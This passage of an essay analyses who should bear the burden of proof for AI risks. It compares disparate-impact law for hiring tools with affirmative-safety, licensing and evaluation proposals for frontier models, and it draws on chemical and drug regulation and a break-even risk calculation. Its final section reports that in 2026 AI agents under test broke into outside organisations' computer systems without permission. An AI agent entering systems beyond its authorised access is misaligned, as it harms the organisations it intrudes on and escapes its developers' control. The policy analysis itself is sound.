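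OpenAI's framework also does not require equally strong evidence before release for every risk. The company is still at an early stage of assessing harmful manipulation, which includes using a model to interfere in elections. It thinks monitoring after deployment may address this risk better than testing beforehand. This may be true, since a model's effect on public opinion is hard to measure in a laboratory. But voters may then be harmed before OpenAI has much evidence about the risk, just as job applicants may be harmed by a hiring rule that no one has tested.

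A company can change a burden it has placed on itself, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy originally committed Anthropic to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company now publishes safety roadmaps and reports on its models' risks.

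Under Anthropic's old policy, a failure to show adequate safeguards was supposed to stop development whatever other companies did. Now the outcome also depends on Anthropic's position in the market. Because a competitor's progress does not make Anthropic's safeguards any more adequate, the policy is now closer to requiring the company to disclose risks than to disprove them. The change may still be sensible, since pausing alone might let a less careful company take the lead.

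The White House accord that OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies joined in September 2026 calls for companies to use external auditors and have a board committee oversee their reports, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. The accord is voluntary and non-binding, so an auditor who found a safety case unconvincing could not use it to prevent a release.

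### A presumption that the AI has malfunctioned

Other designs combine parts of both approaches. Hiller and Sewell (2025), in *Presumptions of AI Malfunction*, would keep the lawsuit but make it easier for the challenger. They propose that courts adopt a rebuttable presumption of malfunction for advanced AI systems that are opaque and make consequential decisions about individuals. The developer or vendor could rebut it by explaining how the system reached its decisions. They extend the presumption to disparate impact and apply it to a current employment case.

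Suppose the warehouse company uses a model bought from a software vendor to reject an applicant, and neither company will explain how the model works. Under existing law, the applicant has to prove a disparity before anyone has to justify the model. Under the presumption, she could start by showing that the model was opaque and had decided whether she got a job. The vendor or the employer would then have to explain it. She would no longer lose just because she could not obtain the employer's pass rates.

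The effect depends on which burden the presumption shifts. Under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a presumption in a civil case normally shifts only the burden of production. The vendor could meet it by presenting pass rates and an engineer's account of how the model scores applicants. The applicant would still have to persuade the judge that the model caused a disparity, but she would be better off because she would have information that the vendor had kept to itself.

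A presumption that shifted the burden of persuasion to the company would help the challenger more, because the company would lose if the judge remained undecided. But Title VII explicitly requires the challenger to demonstrate a disparate impact, so Congress would probably have to make that change. A court that accepted the Office of Legal Counsel's demand for strict proof of causation would be unlikely to adopt even the weaker presumption.

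The presumption changes what triggers the duty to justify but not the default outcome, since the company could keep using its model until somebody sued. It would also have little effect on the release of a frontier model, because releasing a chatbot does not by itself decide anything about an individual. The presumption therefore suits hiring and lending much better than the risk of biological weapons.

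### Independent assessors under SB 813

California's SB 813 concerns who examines the evidence. Lehane describes it as a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks. OpenAI endorsed the bill on 9 September 2026, when the legislature had already passed it and was sending it to Newsom. OpenAI also endorsed a companion bill, AB 1405, which would set registration and independence requirements for AI auditors.

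Qualified assessors would help with one weakness of the Illinois audits, the shortage of people who can do them. But who has the burden of proof would still depend on the legal effect of the assessment. If a developer could release a model despite a bad assessment, the default would be the same as under SB 53. If the law required a good assessment before release, the developer would have to persuade the assessor.

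A favorable assessment could shift the burden towards injured people. An early version of SB 813 would have given certified developers some protection against injury lawsuits. Under such a rule, someone hurt by a certified model would have to overcome that protection as well as prove the rest of the case. Developers would have a reason to seek assessment, but injured people would bear some of the consequences of the assessor's mistakes.

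### A federal evaluation without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a mandatory federal evaluation of the most capable models before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would test a model's abilities and safeguards, assess the resulting risk and recommend improvements. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response.

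CAISI could not approve or block the release. If it found that a model's safeguards failed against most attacks, the developer could publish that finding, explain why it disagreed and release the model anyway. The developer could also go ahead without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline.

The government would bear part of the burden of production, because CAISI would have to do the testing. OpenAI separately proposes that developers explain why any remaining risks are "appropriately managed", which is closer to a safety case. But the developer would not bear a burden of persuasion, since nobody could refuse permission if the explanation was poor.

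Khan argues that "mandatory" is therefore close to advisory. An unfavourable finding could still damage a developer's reputation, and OpenAI wants developers to remain liable for severe harms. These incentives are useful in ordinary cases, but Khan points out that liability would not undo the harm from a biological attack or a model that escapes control.

The deadline also means that if CAISI could evaluate ten models a year and developers submitted fifteen, they could release five without a finished evaluation. The government would most need the results in a busy year like this. Khan suggests giving a late evaluator a limited extension instead of letting the release go ahead automatically. This would protect developers from an indefinite delay without rewarding them for an agency's shortage of staff.

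The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would give the evaluator more power. The National Security Agency (NSA) would have 30 days to review a covered model, with a possible 30-day extension. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, deployment would generally depend on the developer following the NSA's recommendations, but the developer could deploy if the government failed to finish in time.

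The two proposals have the same default when the evaluator is late, but different defaults when the evaluator finds a problem. Under a full affirmative safety rule, the model would stay undeployed in either case. Both proposals would go further than President Trump's executive order of June 2026, which sets up voluntary government testing and does not authorise mandatory licensing.

### Unlawful until justified

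In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale propose making the use of a high-risk AI system unlawful by default, until its developer has justified it to a licensing agency. The developer would have to show that the system was secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate for its purpose and correctable when it made mistakes.

For a hiring model, this would reverse almost every part of a disparate-impact case. The warehouse company's vendor would have to address discrimination before the model rejected any applicants. If the agency could not tell whether the model discriminated, the company could not use it, whereas under Title VII it could.

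Malgieri and Pasquale treat the EU AI Act as a first step towards licensing, but want to broaden and strengthen it. The Act classifies hiring systems as high-risk and requires their makers to meet standards on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight before selling them. However, these makers generally check their own compliance, so no agency has to agree that a system is justified. The EU has postponed these duties for hiring systems until December 2027.

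Malgieri and Pasquale's licensing proposal resembles affirmative safety in its default and timing, but has a different trigger. Affirmative safety covers the most capable models because of what they might do in any setting. The licence would depend on the use, so a simple model that ranks job applicants could need one. A frontier model could fall under both if an employer used it for hiring.

A rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer must also give the developer a way to meet it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until the government set up a new safety agency. During the pause, a developer apparently could not get permission whatever evidence it offered, so the bill would begin as a ban. The agency Malgieri and Pasquale propose, by contrast, would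 exist to consider the developer's evidence.

The table applies the main rules to a case where nobody can determine whether a system is dangerous. The danger is that the system discriminates, for the hiring rules, or that a frontier model could cause a catastrophe, for the others.

| Rule | What starts the duty | Who judges the evidence | What happens if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
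| Title VII | Proof of a disparity | A court | The employer keeps using the system |
| Presumption of malfunction, in its weaker form | A lawsuit over an opaque system's decision | A court | The company must explain the system, but then wins |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Training compute and company revenue | The state, on compliance only | The developer may release the model |
| Anthropic's draft bill, power to halt a model | A near-term risk of mass harm | A federal judge | The developer may release the model |
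| OpenAI's federal proposal | A planned release of a highly capable model | CAISI, which can only advise | The developer may release the model |
| EU AI Act, frontier models | Training compute | The developer, then the Commission | The developer may release the model, but the Commission can intervene |
| American AI Security Act | A planned release | The NSA | Release generally depends on the NSA's recommendations, unless it is late |
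| OpenAI's own framework | A planned release | OpenAI | OpenAI decides whether the risk is acceptable |
| Malgieri and Pasquale's licence | A planned high-risk use | A licensing agency | The system stays out of use |

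## Who should carry the burden before any harm has occurred

Under Title VII, a doubtful hiring test can stay in use until someone proves a disparity, while under affirmative safety a doubtful model stays off the market. Whether that difference makes sense depends on why the law assigns the burden of proof to one side. The usual reasons are that one kind of mistake does more harm than the other, that one side has better access to the evidence, that some harms cannot be repaired, that a burden encourages whoever bears it to investigate, and that delaying a useful activity postpones its benefits. Some of these reasons apply equally to employers and AI developers, so they cannot explain why the two rules differ.

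### The cost of each kind of mistake

Most US civil cases use the "more likely than not" standard, which lawyers usually defend by assuming that a mistaken verdict is equally bad whichever side it favors. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, argues that this would be true only by coincidence. He compares the problem to medicine, where a doctor may sensibly give a cheap, harmless treatment to a patient who probably does not need it, but should be almost certain of the diagnosis before starting a dangerous treatment.

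Kaplow distinguishes between judging past acts and regulating future conduct. When a court punishes a past act, it mainly affects other people's decisions. The prospect of liability deters harmful acts, but the fear of a mistaken verdict also discourages harmless ones, an effect Kaplow calls "chilling". A licensing decision directly permits or prevents an activity, so the regulator has to compare the harm that refusing a licence would prevent with the benefit that would be lost. For example, a driving examiner should demand stronger evidence of safety from someone who will transport hazardous substances than from an ordinary driver.

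Applying this theory to hiring tests and AI models is an inference. An affirmative safety case is close to a licence application. A disparate-impact case mixes compensation with prevention, because a court can award lost pay and order the employer to stop using the test, and the prospect of a lawsuit influences which tests other employers adopt.

### A break-even calculation

Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *L* the loss if the developer deploys a dangerous model, and *B* the benefit lost if a regulator holds back a safe one. Deploying the model carries an expected loss of *pL*, and holding it back carries an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*B*. Deployment is better when

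*pL* < (1 − *p*)*B*

Rearranging gives

*p* < *B* / (*L* + *B*)

The right-hand side is the break-even chance of danger. These figures are illustrative:

| Loss from deploying a dangerous model | Benefit lost by holding back a safe one | Break-even chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 billion | 50% |
| $100 billion | $10 billion | 9% |
| $2 trillion | $10 billion | 0.5% |
| $2 trillion | $200 billion | 9% |
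| $20 trillion | $10 billion | 0.05% |

If a dangerous model would cause a $2 trillion loss and a safe one would bring a $10 billion benefit, a regulator should hold back even a model that is 99% likely to be safe, because the expected loss is $20 billion and the expected benefit is only $9.9 billion. If the regulator could act only when danger was more likely than not, it would have to allow a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous, accepting an expected loss of $200 billion for an expected benefit of $9 billion.

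The threshold depends only on the ratio of the possible loss (*L*) to the possible benefit (*B*), so high stakes alone do not justify lowering it. Kaplow makes the same point about criminal trials, where serious charges make it worse both to acquit the guilty and to convict the innocent. Someone who argues for a strict rule for AI developers has to show that the possible loss is much larger than the possible benefit.

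For an ordinary hiring test, the two costs are often closer. Suppose a useless test would cost the warehouse company's rejected applicants $80,000 in wages, and a useful one would save the company $80,000. The break-even chance that the test is useless is then 50%, which roughly matches the civil standard of proof. If a vendor sells the same test to 1,000 employers, both figures grow a thousandfold and the break-even stays the same. But the harm to each applicant may also grow, because someone who fails the test at one company can no longer avoid it by applying to another.

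A low break-even probability of danger does not by itself show that the developer should bear the burden. In Kaplow's basic model, the default outcome does not matter, because the decision-maker sees the same evidence either way and the default settles only exact ties. A regulator that had to show at least a 0.5% chance of danger would reach the same decisions as one that required developers to show the chance was below 0.5%. In practice, the burden changes the evidence, because it affects who gathers it and whether anyone brings a case. It also affects what happens before a decision is made.

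### What the calculation leaves out

There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate *p*, and expert guesses are hard to apply to a single model. *Affirmative safety* cites a 2023 estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 10% to 25% chance that AI will cause a civilisation-scale catastrophe. If 100 model releases shared that risk equally, each would carry a risk of roughly 0.1% to 0.3%. That is below the break-even probability if the loss is $2 trillion but well above it if the loss is $20 trillion, so two people who agree about the probability can still disagree about deployment.

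If the benefit is $10 billion, the 1 in 100,000 limits in *Affirmative safety* break even at a loss of about $1 quadrillion, which is several times the yearly output of the world economy. A regulator could defend this figure more easily for human extinction than for a biological attack that kills thousands of people.

The burden of persuasion matters most in these disagreements. If credible estimates of *p* run from 0.1% to 3%, with a break-even of 0.5%, a regulator may be unable to decide whether a model's *p* is above or below the break-even. The developer then loses if it has the burden, and the public bears the risk if the regulator has it.

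The calculation also assumes that the only choices are to release the model now or never. Suppose *p* is 0.3%, so that releasing it now is better than never releasing it. The expected loss from the chance that it is dangerous is still $6 billion. If three months of testing would reveal whether the model was dangerous, and the delay would cost $2.5 billion, testing first would be better than either choice. Even a test that caught half of dangerous models, and never rejected a safe one, would prevent an expected loss of $3 billion, which is more than the delay would cost. A duty to investigate can therefore make sense when the risk is too low to justify a ban.

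People may also want more protection against disasters than expected values imply. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) notes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the average loss from the gamble is $19.80. Expected values also leave out who gains and who loses. A developer receives part of the benefit from releasing a model, while a catastrophe could hurt people who never used it or agreed to the risk.

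### Evidence, incentives and repair

The employer and the developer each hold most of the relevant records, which is a reason to put a burden on the business under both rules. This supports making the employer prove business necessity, but it counts against making a rejected applicant prove a disparity from records that the employer holds.

When someone else has the burden of proof, employers and AI developers both have a reason not to investigate. An employer that studies its hiring test may create evidence for a future challenger, so it may prefer not to look until somebody sues. Similarly, if a regulator has to prove that a model is dangerous, each additional test the developer runs could produce evidence against it. Requiring a business to justify its hiring test or model in advance reverses this incentive, because the business can't meet the requirement without evidence.

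The harms that the two rules address differ more in whether they can be repaired. A court can order an employer to hire a rejected applicant and pay her lost wages. This remedy is imperfect because she may have spent years in a worse job, and applicants who never discover the disparity receive nothing. But no court can repair a catastrophe that kills thousands of people, and the company responsible may be unable to pay the damages.

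*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem with nuclear power, where the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps US liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. An accident could cause more damage than the capped compensation would cover.

The prospect of paying damages can still encourage precautions. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case in which a court held a tugboat's owner responsible for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio receiver. Few tugboats carried one at the time, but a radio was cheap compared with the cargo. Similarly, an AI developer might not escape liability by showing that its competitors were equally careless.

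This incentive weakens when the possible loss exceeds the company's assets. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion and would earn the entire $10 billion benefit from a release. Because the developer can lose at most $500 billion, the release is profitable on average if the chance of danger is below about 2%. For society, which could lose $2 trillion, the break-even chance is still 0.5%. Liability alone would not deter the developer from a release with a 1% chance of danger, even though the expected loss would be $20 billion.

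The drawbacks of reviewing everything in advance also differ between the two rules. Employers throughout the economy use hiring requirements, and an agency that had to approve each one would delay many harmless decisions. Some small employers would probably abandon useful tests because applying for approval would cost more than the tests were worth. Only a few companies release frontier models, so a regulator could review every release. Delaying a model might do far more harm than delaying a hiring requirement, however, because millions of people might use one model.

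Whether harm can be repaired and how many reviews would be needed therefore justify the difference between the rules better than access to evidence does. They also suggest an exception for hiring models that many employers share. One review could cover thousands of employers, and finding a disparity before use would protect applicants who might otherwise never learn why so many companies had rejected them.

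### What happened with chemicals

Under the original US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), the government bore the burden of proof and had too little evidence to meet it. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, explains that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to prove "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a chemical. Manufacturers had no routine duty to assess their chemicals. The EPA could require tests, but it needed substantial information about the risk to justify each requirement, and each took two to ten years to finalise.

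After 35 years, basic toxicity data existed for only a few thousand of the 84,000 chemicals that companies had introduced into US commerce. The EPA had restricted five chemicals under the "unreasonable risk" standard. In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down the EPA's ban on most uses of asbestos, partly because the agency had not fully analysed the costs and benefits of less drastic measures.

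Sachs borrows the term "strategic ignorance" from the law professor Wendy Wagner to describe the incentive this created not to test chemicals. A manufacturer that tested a chemical might give the EPA the evidence the agency needed to restrict it. The threat of private lawsuits probably strengthened the incentive, because research that revealed a hazard could also help an injured customer sue.

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, reversed the incentive with a rule known as "No Data, No Market". A company that makes or imports ten tons or more of a chemical must submit basic toxicity data before selling it in the EU. In the previous 30 years, European regulators had required only 70 risk assessments for more than 30,000 chemicals.

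This contrast strongly supports making companies produce evidence, but it supports making them prove safety less strongly. The data requirement Sachs describes is mainly a burden of production. TSCA's five restrictions also do not show how many chemicals were dangerous. So few restrictions would be correct if nearly all the chemicals were safe, but nobody had enough data to tell. Congress substantially amended TSCA in 2016, so these figures describe only the original system.

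A similar rule for AI could require developers to run a standard set of evaluations before release, without yet requiring a regulator to find the results convincing. This would go further than California's SB 53, which lets developers choose much of what they test. The government also wouldn't have to prove danger before asking for the evidence.

### What happened with drugs

US drug law shows why it matters what happens when a regulator does not act. Congress began requiring applications for new drugs in 1938, after the medicine Elixir Sulfanilamide had poisoned more than 100 people. Until 1962, an application counted as approved unless the government issued an order against it. Since then, manufacturers have needed affirmative approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and have had to show that a drug is both safe and effective.

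Before 1962, a slow review could put a drug on sale, but now it keeps the drug off the market. The American AI Security Act would follow the older approach if the National Security Agency missed its deadline, while an affirmative safety rule would follow the one Congress adopted in 1962.

Critics of precaution often claim that requiring approval would have prevented important inventions, including antibiotics. Sachs replies that US companies have continued to develop antibiotics under the FDA system, and that the US drug industry became the most innovative and profitable in the world. This is good evidence that an industry can survive a strict burden of proof, but it does not show how many useful drugs arrived late or not at all.

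Sunstein uses the term "drug lag" for the harm to patients who would have benefited from a drug while the regulator was reviewing it. These patients are harder to identify than the victims of a dangerous drug, so a regulator may face more criticism for approving a bad product than for delaying a good one. An AI regulator would probably face the same pressure. If a delayed model would have helped researchers find a treatment, the patients might never know that the delay had harmed them.

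Drugs are also easier to test than frontier models. A manufacturer can give a drug to volunteers, compare them with people who did not receive it, and measure the benefits and side effects. A frontier model could harm people who never use it, and even a large trial provides little evidence about very rare catastrophes. The FDA example suggests that requiring permission is practical, but it does not show that AI developers can produce equally good evidence.

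### The precautionary principle and its critics

The precautionary principle is the idea of acting against a serious danger before scientists fully understand it. A weak version appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Sachs defends a strong version, which presumes that government should regulate a seriously threatening activity and puts the burden of overcoming that presumption on whoever wants to carry it out. Affirmative safety applies the strong version to AI.

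Sunstein accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle but thinks the strong one is incoherent, because refusing to allow an activity can also cause serious harm. For example, a proposed US limit on arsenic in drinking water would have cost more than $200 million a year, and estimates of the lives it would save ranged from about five to just over 100 a year. Some researchers think that very expensive regulations also cause deaths by making people poorer, and by one estimate that spending could lead to as many as 30 deaths. Sunstein does not endorse the estimate, but it shows why a requirement to take precautions against every possible risk would forbid both adopting and rejecting the rule.

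The same problem arises with AI in cybersecurity. Lehane cites OpenAI president Greg Brockman's idea of a "defenders window", a limited period in which advanced AI can help people repair important systems before powerful hacking abilities become widespread. Holding back a model during that period might prevent some attacks but leave other systems vulnerable. A regulator that considered only misuse of the new model would miss the harm from leaving those systems unrepaired.

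Sunstein also argues that precaution seems workable because people overlook some of the risks. They notice losses more than missed benefits, and vivid dangers more than ordinary ones. These biases could make people too cautious about AI, but Sunstein acknowledges that people can also be too optimistic and neglect distant risks. We cannot tell from psychology alone which error people are more likely to make about an unprecedented catastrophe.

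Sachs replies that a strong precautionary rule need not demand zero risk or cover every activity. Lawmakers can require a serious threat before the burden shifts, choose how much risk to accept, and even make a company prove that its activity's benefits exceed its costs. This answers the charge of paralysis well, because a rule that specifies one danger and one standard gives clear instructions. But lawmakers could still choose the wrong standard, and Sachs concedes that a strong precautionary rule would not suit every risk.

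Calculating expected value is a better general method than always favouring precaution. Tomasik argues in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* that placing a strong burden on only one side can lead to extreme conclusions. He still thinks expected value justifies considerable caution about new and transformative technologies. The break-even calculation also supports such caution when the possible loss is far larger than the benefit.

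Sunstein's views on catastrophe also limit how far his criticism applies to frontier AI. He thinks a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves "extremely serious attention", even though the expected loss is one death. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that he supports a large margin of safety when the probability of a potential catastrophe cannot be calculated. His objections are more persuasive against strict limits on smaller, repairable harms.

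*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues against delaying precautions until regulators know more, because delay can be extremely damaging when a harm spreads quickly. Suppose a harm doubles every week, while a precaution costs the same amount each week. After four weeks the harm is 16 times its original size, but the precaution has cost only four times its weekly amount. This argument depends on the harm actually spreading that way, which a regulator would have to assess for each risk. Experience with TSCA also suggests that waiting produces little knowledge if nobody has a reason to collect it.

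### Whether the burden amounts to a ban

If developers must prove a frontier model is safe, and nobody knows how, the rule amounts to a ban. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends strict affirmative safety for a single, centralised project to build very advanced AI, but concedes that developers may be unable to write watertight safety cases for such models before training them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes methods for writing AI safety cases as still at an early stage, and treats it as an open question whether they suit such a fast-changing technology.

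One reply is to require evidence rather than proof. A developer could submit test results, an account of its safeguards and reasons for thinking the remaining risk is low. Reviewers could accept weaker evidence for a limited release to vetted customers than for publishing the whole model. This would turn many apparent bans into restrictions on how a developer releases its model.

The reply is incomplete without a standard for how much evidence is enough. If a developer can satisfy the rule by reporting that it looked for problems and found none, it has only a burden of production. If the regulator demands near certainty, changing "proof" to "evidence" makes little difference. A useful rule would state the largest acceptable risk and how confident the reviewer has to be that the model's risk is below that limit.

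Some models might still fail, and supporters should admit that these models would be banned for as long as the evidence remained inadequate. Such a ban is reasonable when the chance of danger could exceed the break-even level and a limited release would not reduce it enough. It is much harder to defend when a regulator applies the same standard to models whose worst plausible harm is small or repairable.

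Developers could meet their burden without making anyone safer. A regulator might accept thousands of pages of documents that only large companies can afford to prepare, or focus on a narrow test because it is easy to score. Large developers would then gain protection from smaller competitors without addressing the main danger. This is a practical reason to let developers use different kinds of evidence and to let independent reviewers question whether that evidence is relevant.

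A regulator could also abuse the power to refuse permission for political ends. Kaplow argues that a government may use legal proceedings against its opponents, and that a demanding standard of proof can protect them. An AI regulator that could reject any safety case it found unconvincing might favour companies with political connections. Published standards, written reasons and a right to appeal would reduce this danger while leaving the burden on the developer, though appeals would be meaningless if courts deferred too much to the regulator.

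### Rivals who do not follow the rule

A careful developer that waits may lose customers and influence to a less careful one. This concern helps explain why Anthropic abandoned its unconditional commitment to pause. Lehane also warns against a US law that would drive innovation overseas.

The rival's likely behaviour changes the break-even calculation. Suppose a rival is 90% likely to release an equally dangerous model anyway. Holding back the first model then prevents, on average, only a tenth of the $2 trillion loss, or $200 billion. If the benefit lost is still $10 billion, the break-even chance of danger rises from 0.5% to about 4.8%.

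But the rival's model may also provide most of the same benefits. If holding back the first model costs the public only a tenth of the $10 billion, the break-even returns to about 0.5%. Predicting that somebody else will do the same is therefore not enough to justify releasing first. Releasing first might be better if the careful developer's model would displace a more dangerous one, but it could also encourage the rival to move faster.

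A rule that applies to every developer in a market reduces the problem. REACH covers imports as well as chemicals made in Europe, so US companies have to submit data to sell to European customers. The government of a large market could require safety cases from foreign AI developers in the same way.

Control over market access gives a regulator less power over AI than over chemicals. A foreign developer could train a dangerous model without selling it in the EU or the United States, and someone could still use that model to attack either place. A national burden of proof can make the largest sellers more careful, but covering developers that do not want access to those markets would require an agreement between governments.

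### When agents under test enter outside systems

The phrase "before any harm has occurred" no longer fits all the evidence. In 2026, AI agents under test entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission. These incidents were not catastrophes, but the organisations suffered intrusions before the developers released the models involved. Kierans and colleagues warned in 2025 that risks can arise during development, including when a company uses an advanced model internally. A duty that starts only when a developer plans a public release would come too late for such cases.

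These incidents could support a rule like the one in employment law. A regulator or an affected organisation would first show that a developer's agent had entered an outside system without authorisation. Before continuing similar tests, the developer would then have to persuade the regulator that it had corrected the problem. This would answer the complaint that regulation relies on speculation, because an actual incident would trigger the duty.

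Lehane supports prompt written notice to an organisation when a model gets past the organisation's security without authorisation and materially accesses, alters or destroys its protected systems or confidential information. Such a duty would help outsiders make the first showing, but it could also encourage developers to monitor poorly so that they discover fewer incidents to report. Regulators would need to require monitoring as well as disclosure, and should not assume that the company with the most reports is the most dangerous.

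Shifting the burden after an incident works best when the harm is limited and likely to recur. Suppose AI agents would break into 20 systems a year, causing $10 million of damage each time. If the first incident leads to a complete fix, the rule prevents 19 of the 20 break-ins, or 95% of the yearly damage. The rule would prevent none of the loss from a $2 trillion catastrophe if that were the first incident.

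Near misses can be useful evidence if they resemble the catastrophe that might follow, as damaged seals on earlier shuttle flights did before the Challenger disaster. A break-in helps a regulator judge whether a developer can contain its agents, but it is little help in judging whether a chatbot could help somebody make a biological weapon. A regulator that waited for a relevant incident might get no warning before the first successful attack.

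Shifting the burden after a first showing is a sensible response to break-ins that developers can detect and other people can recover from. If a harm could be catastrophic the first time it occurs, the developer has to justify its precautions before release, or before training or testing begins if the danger could arise during that work.
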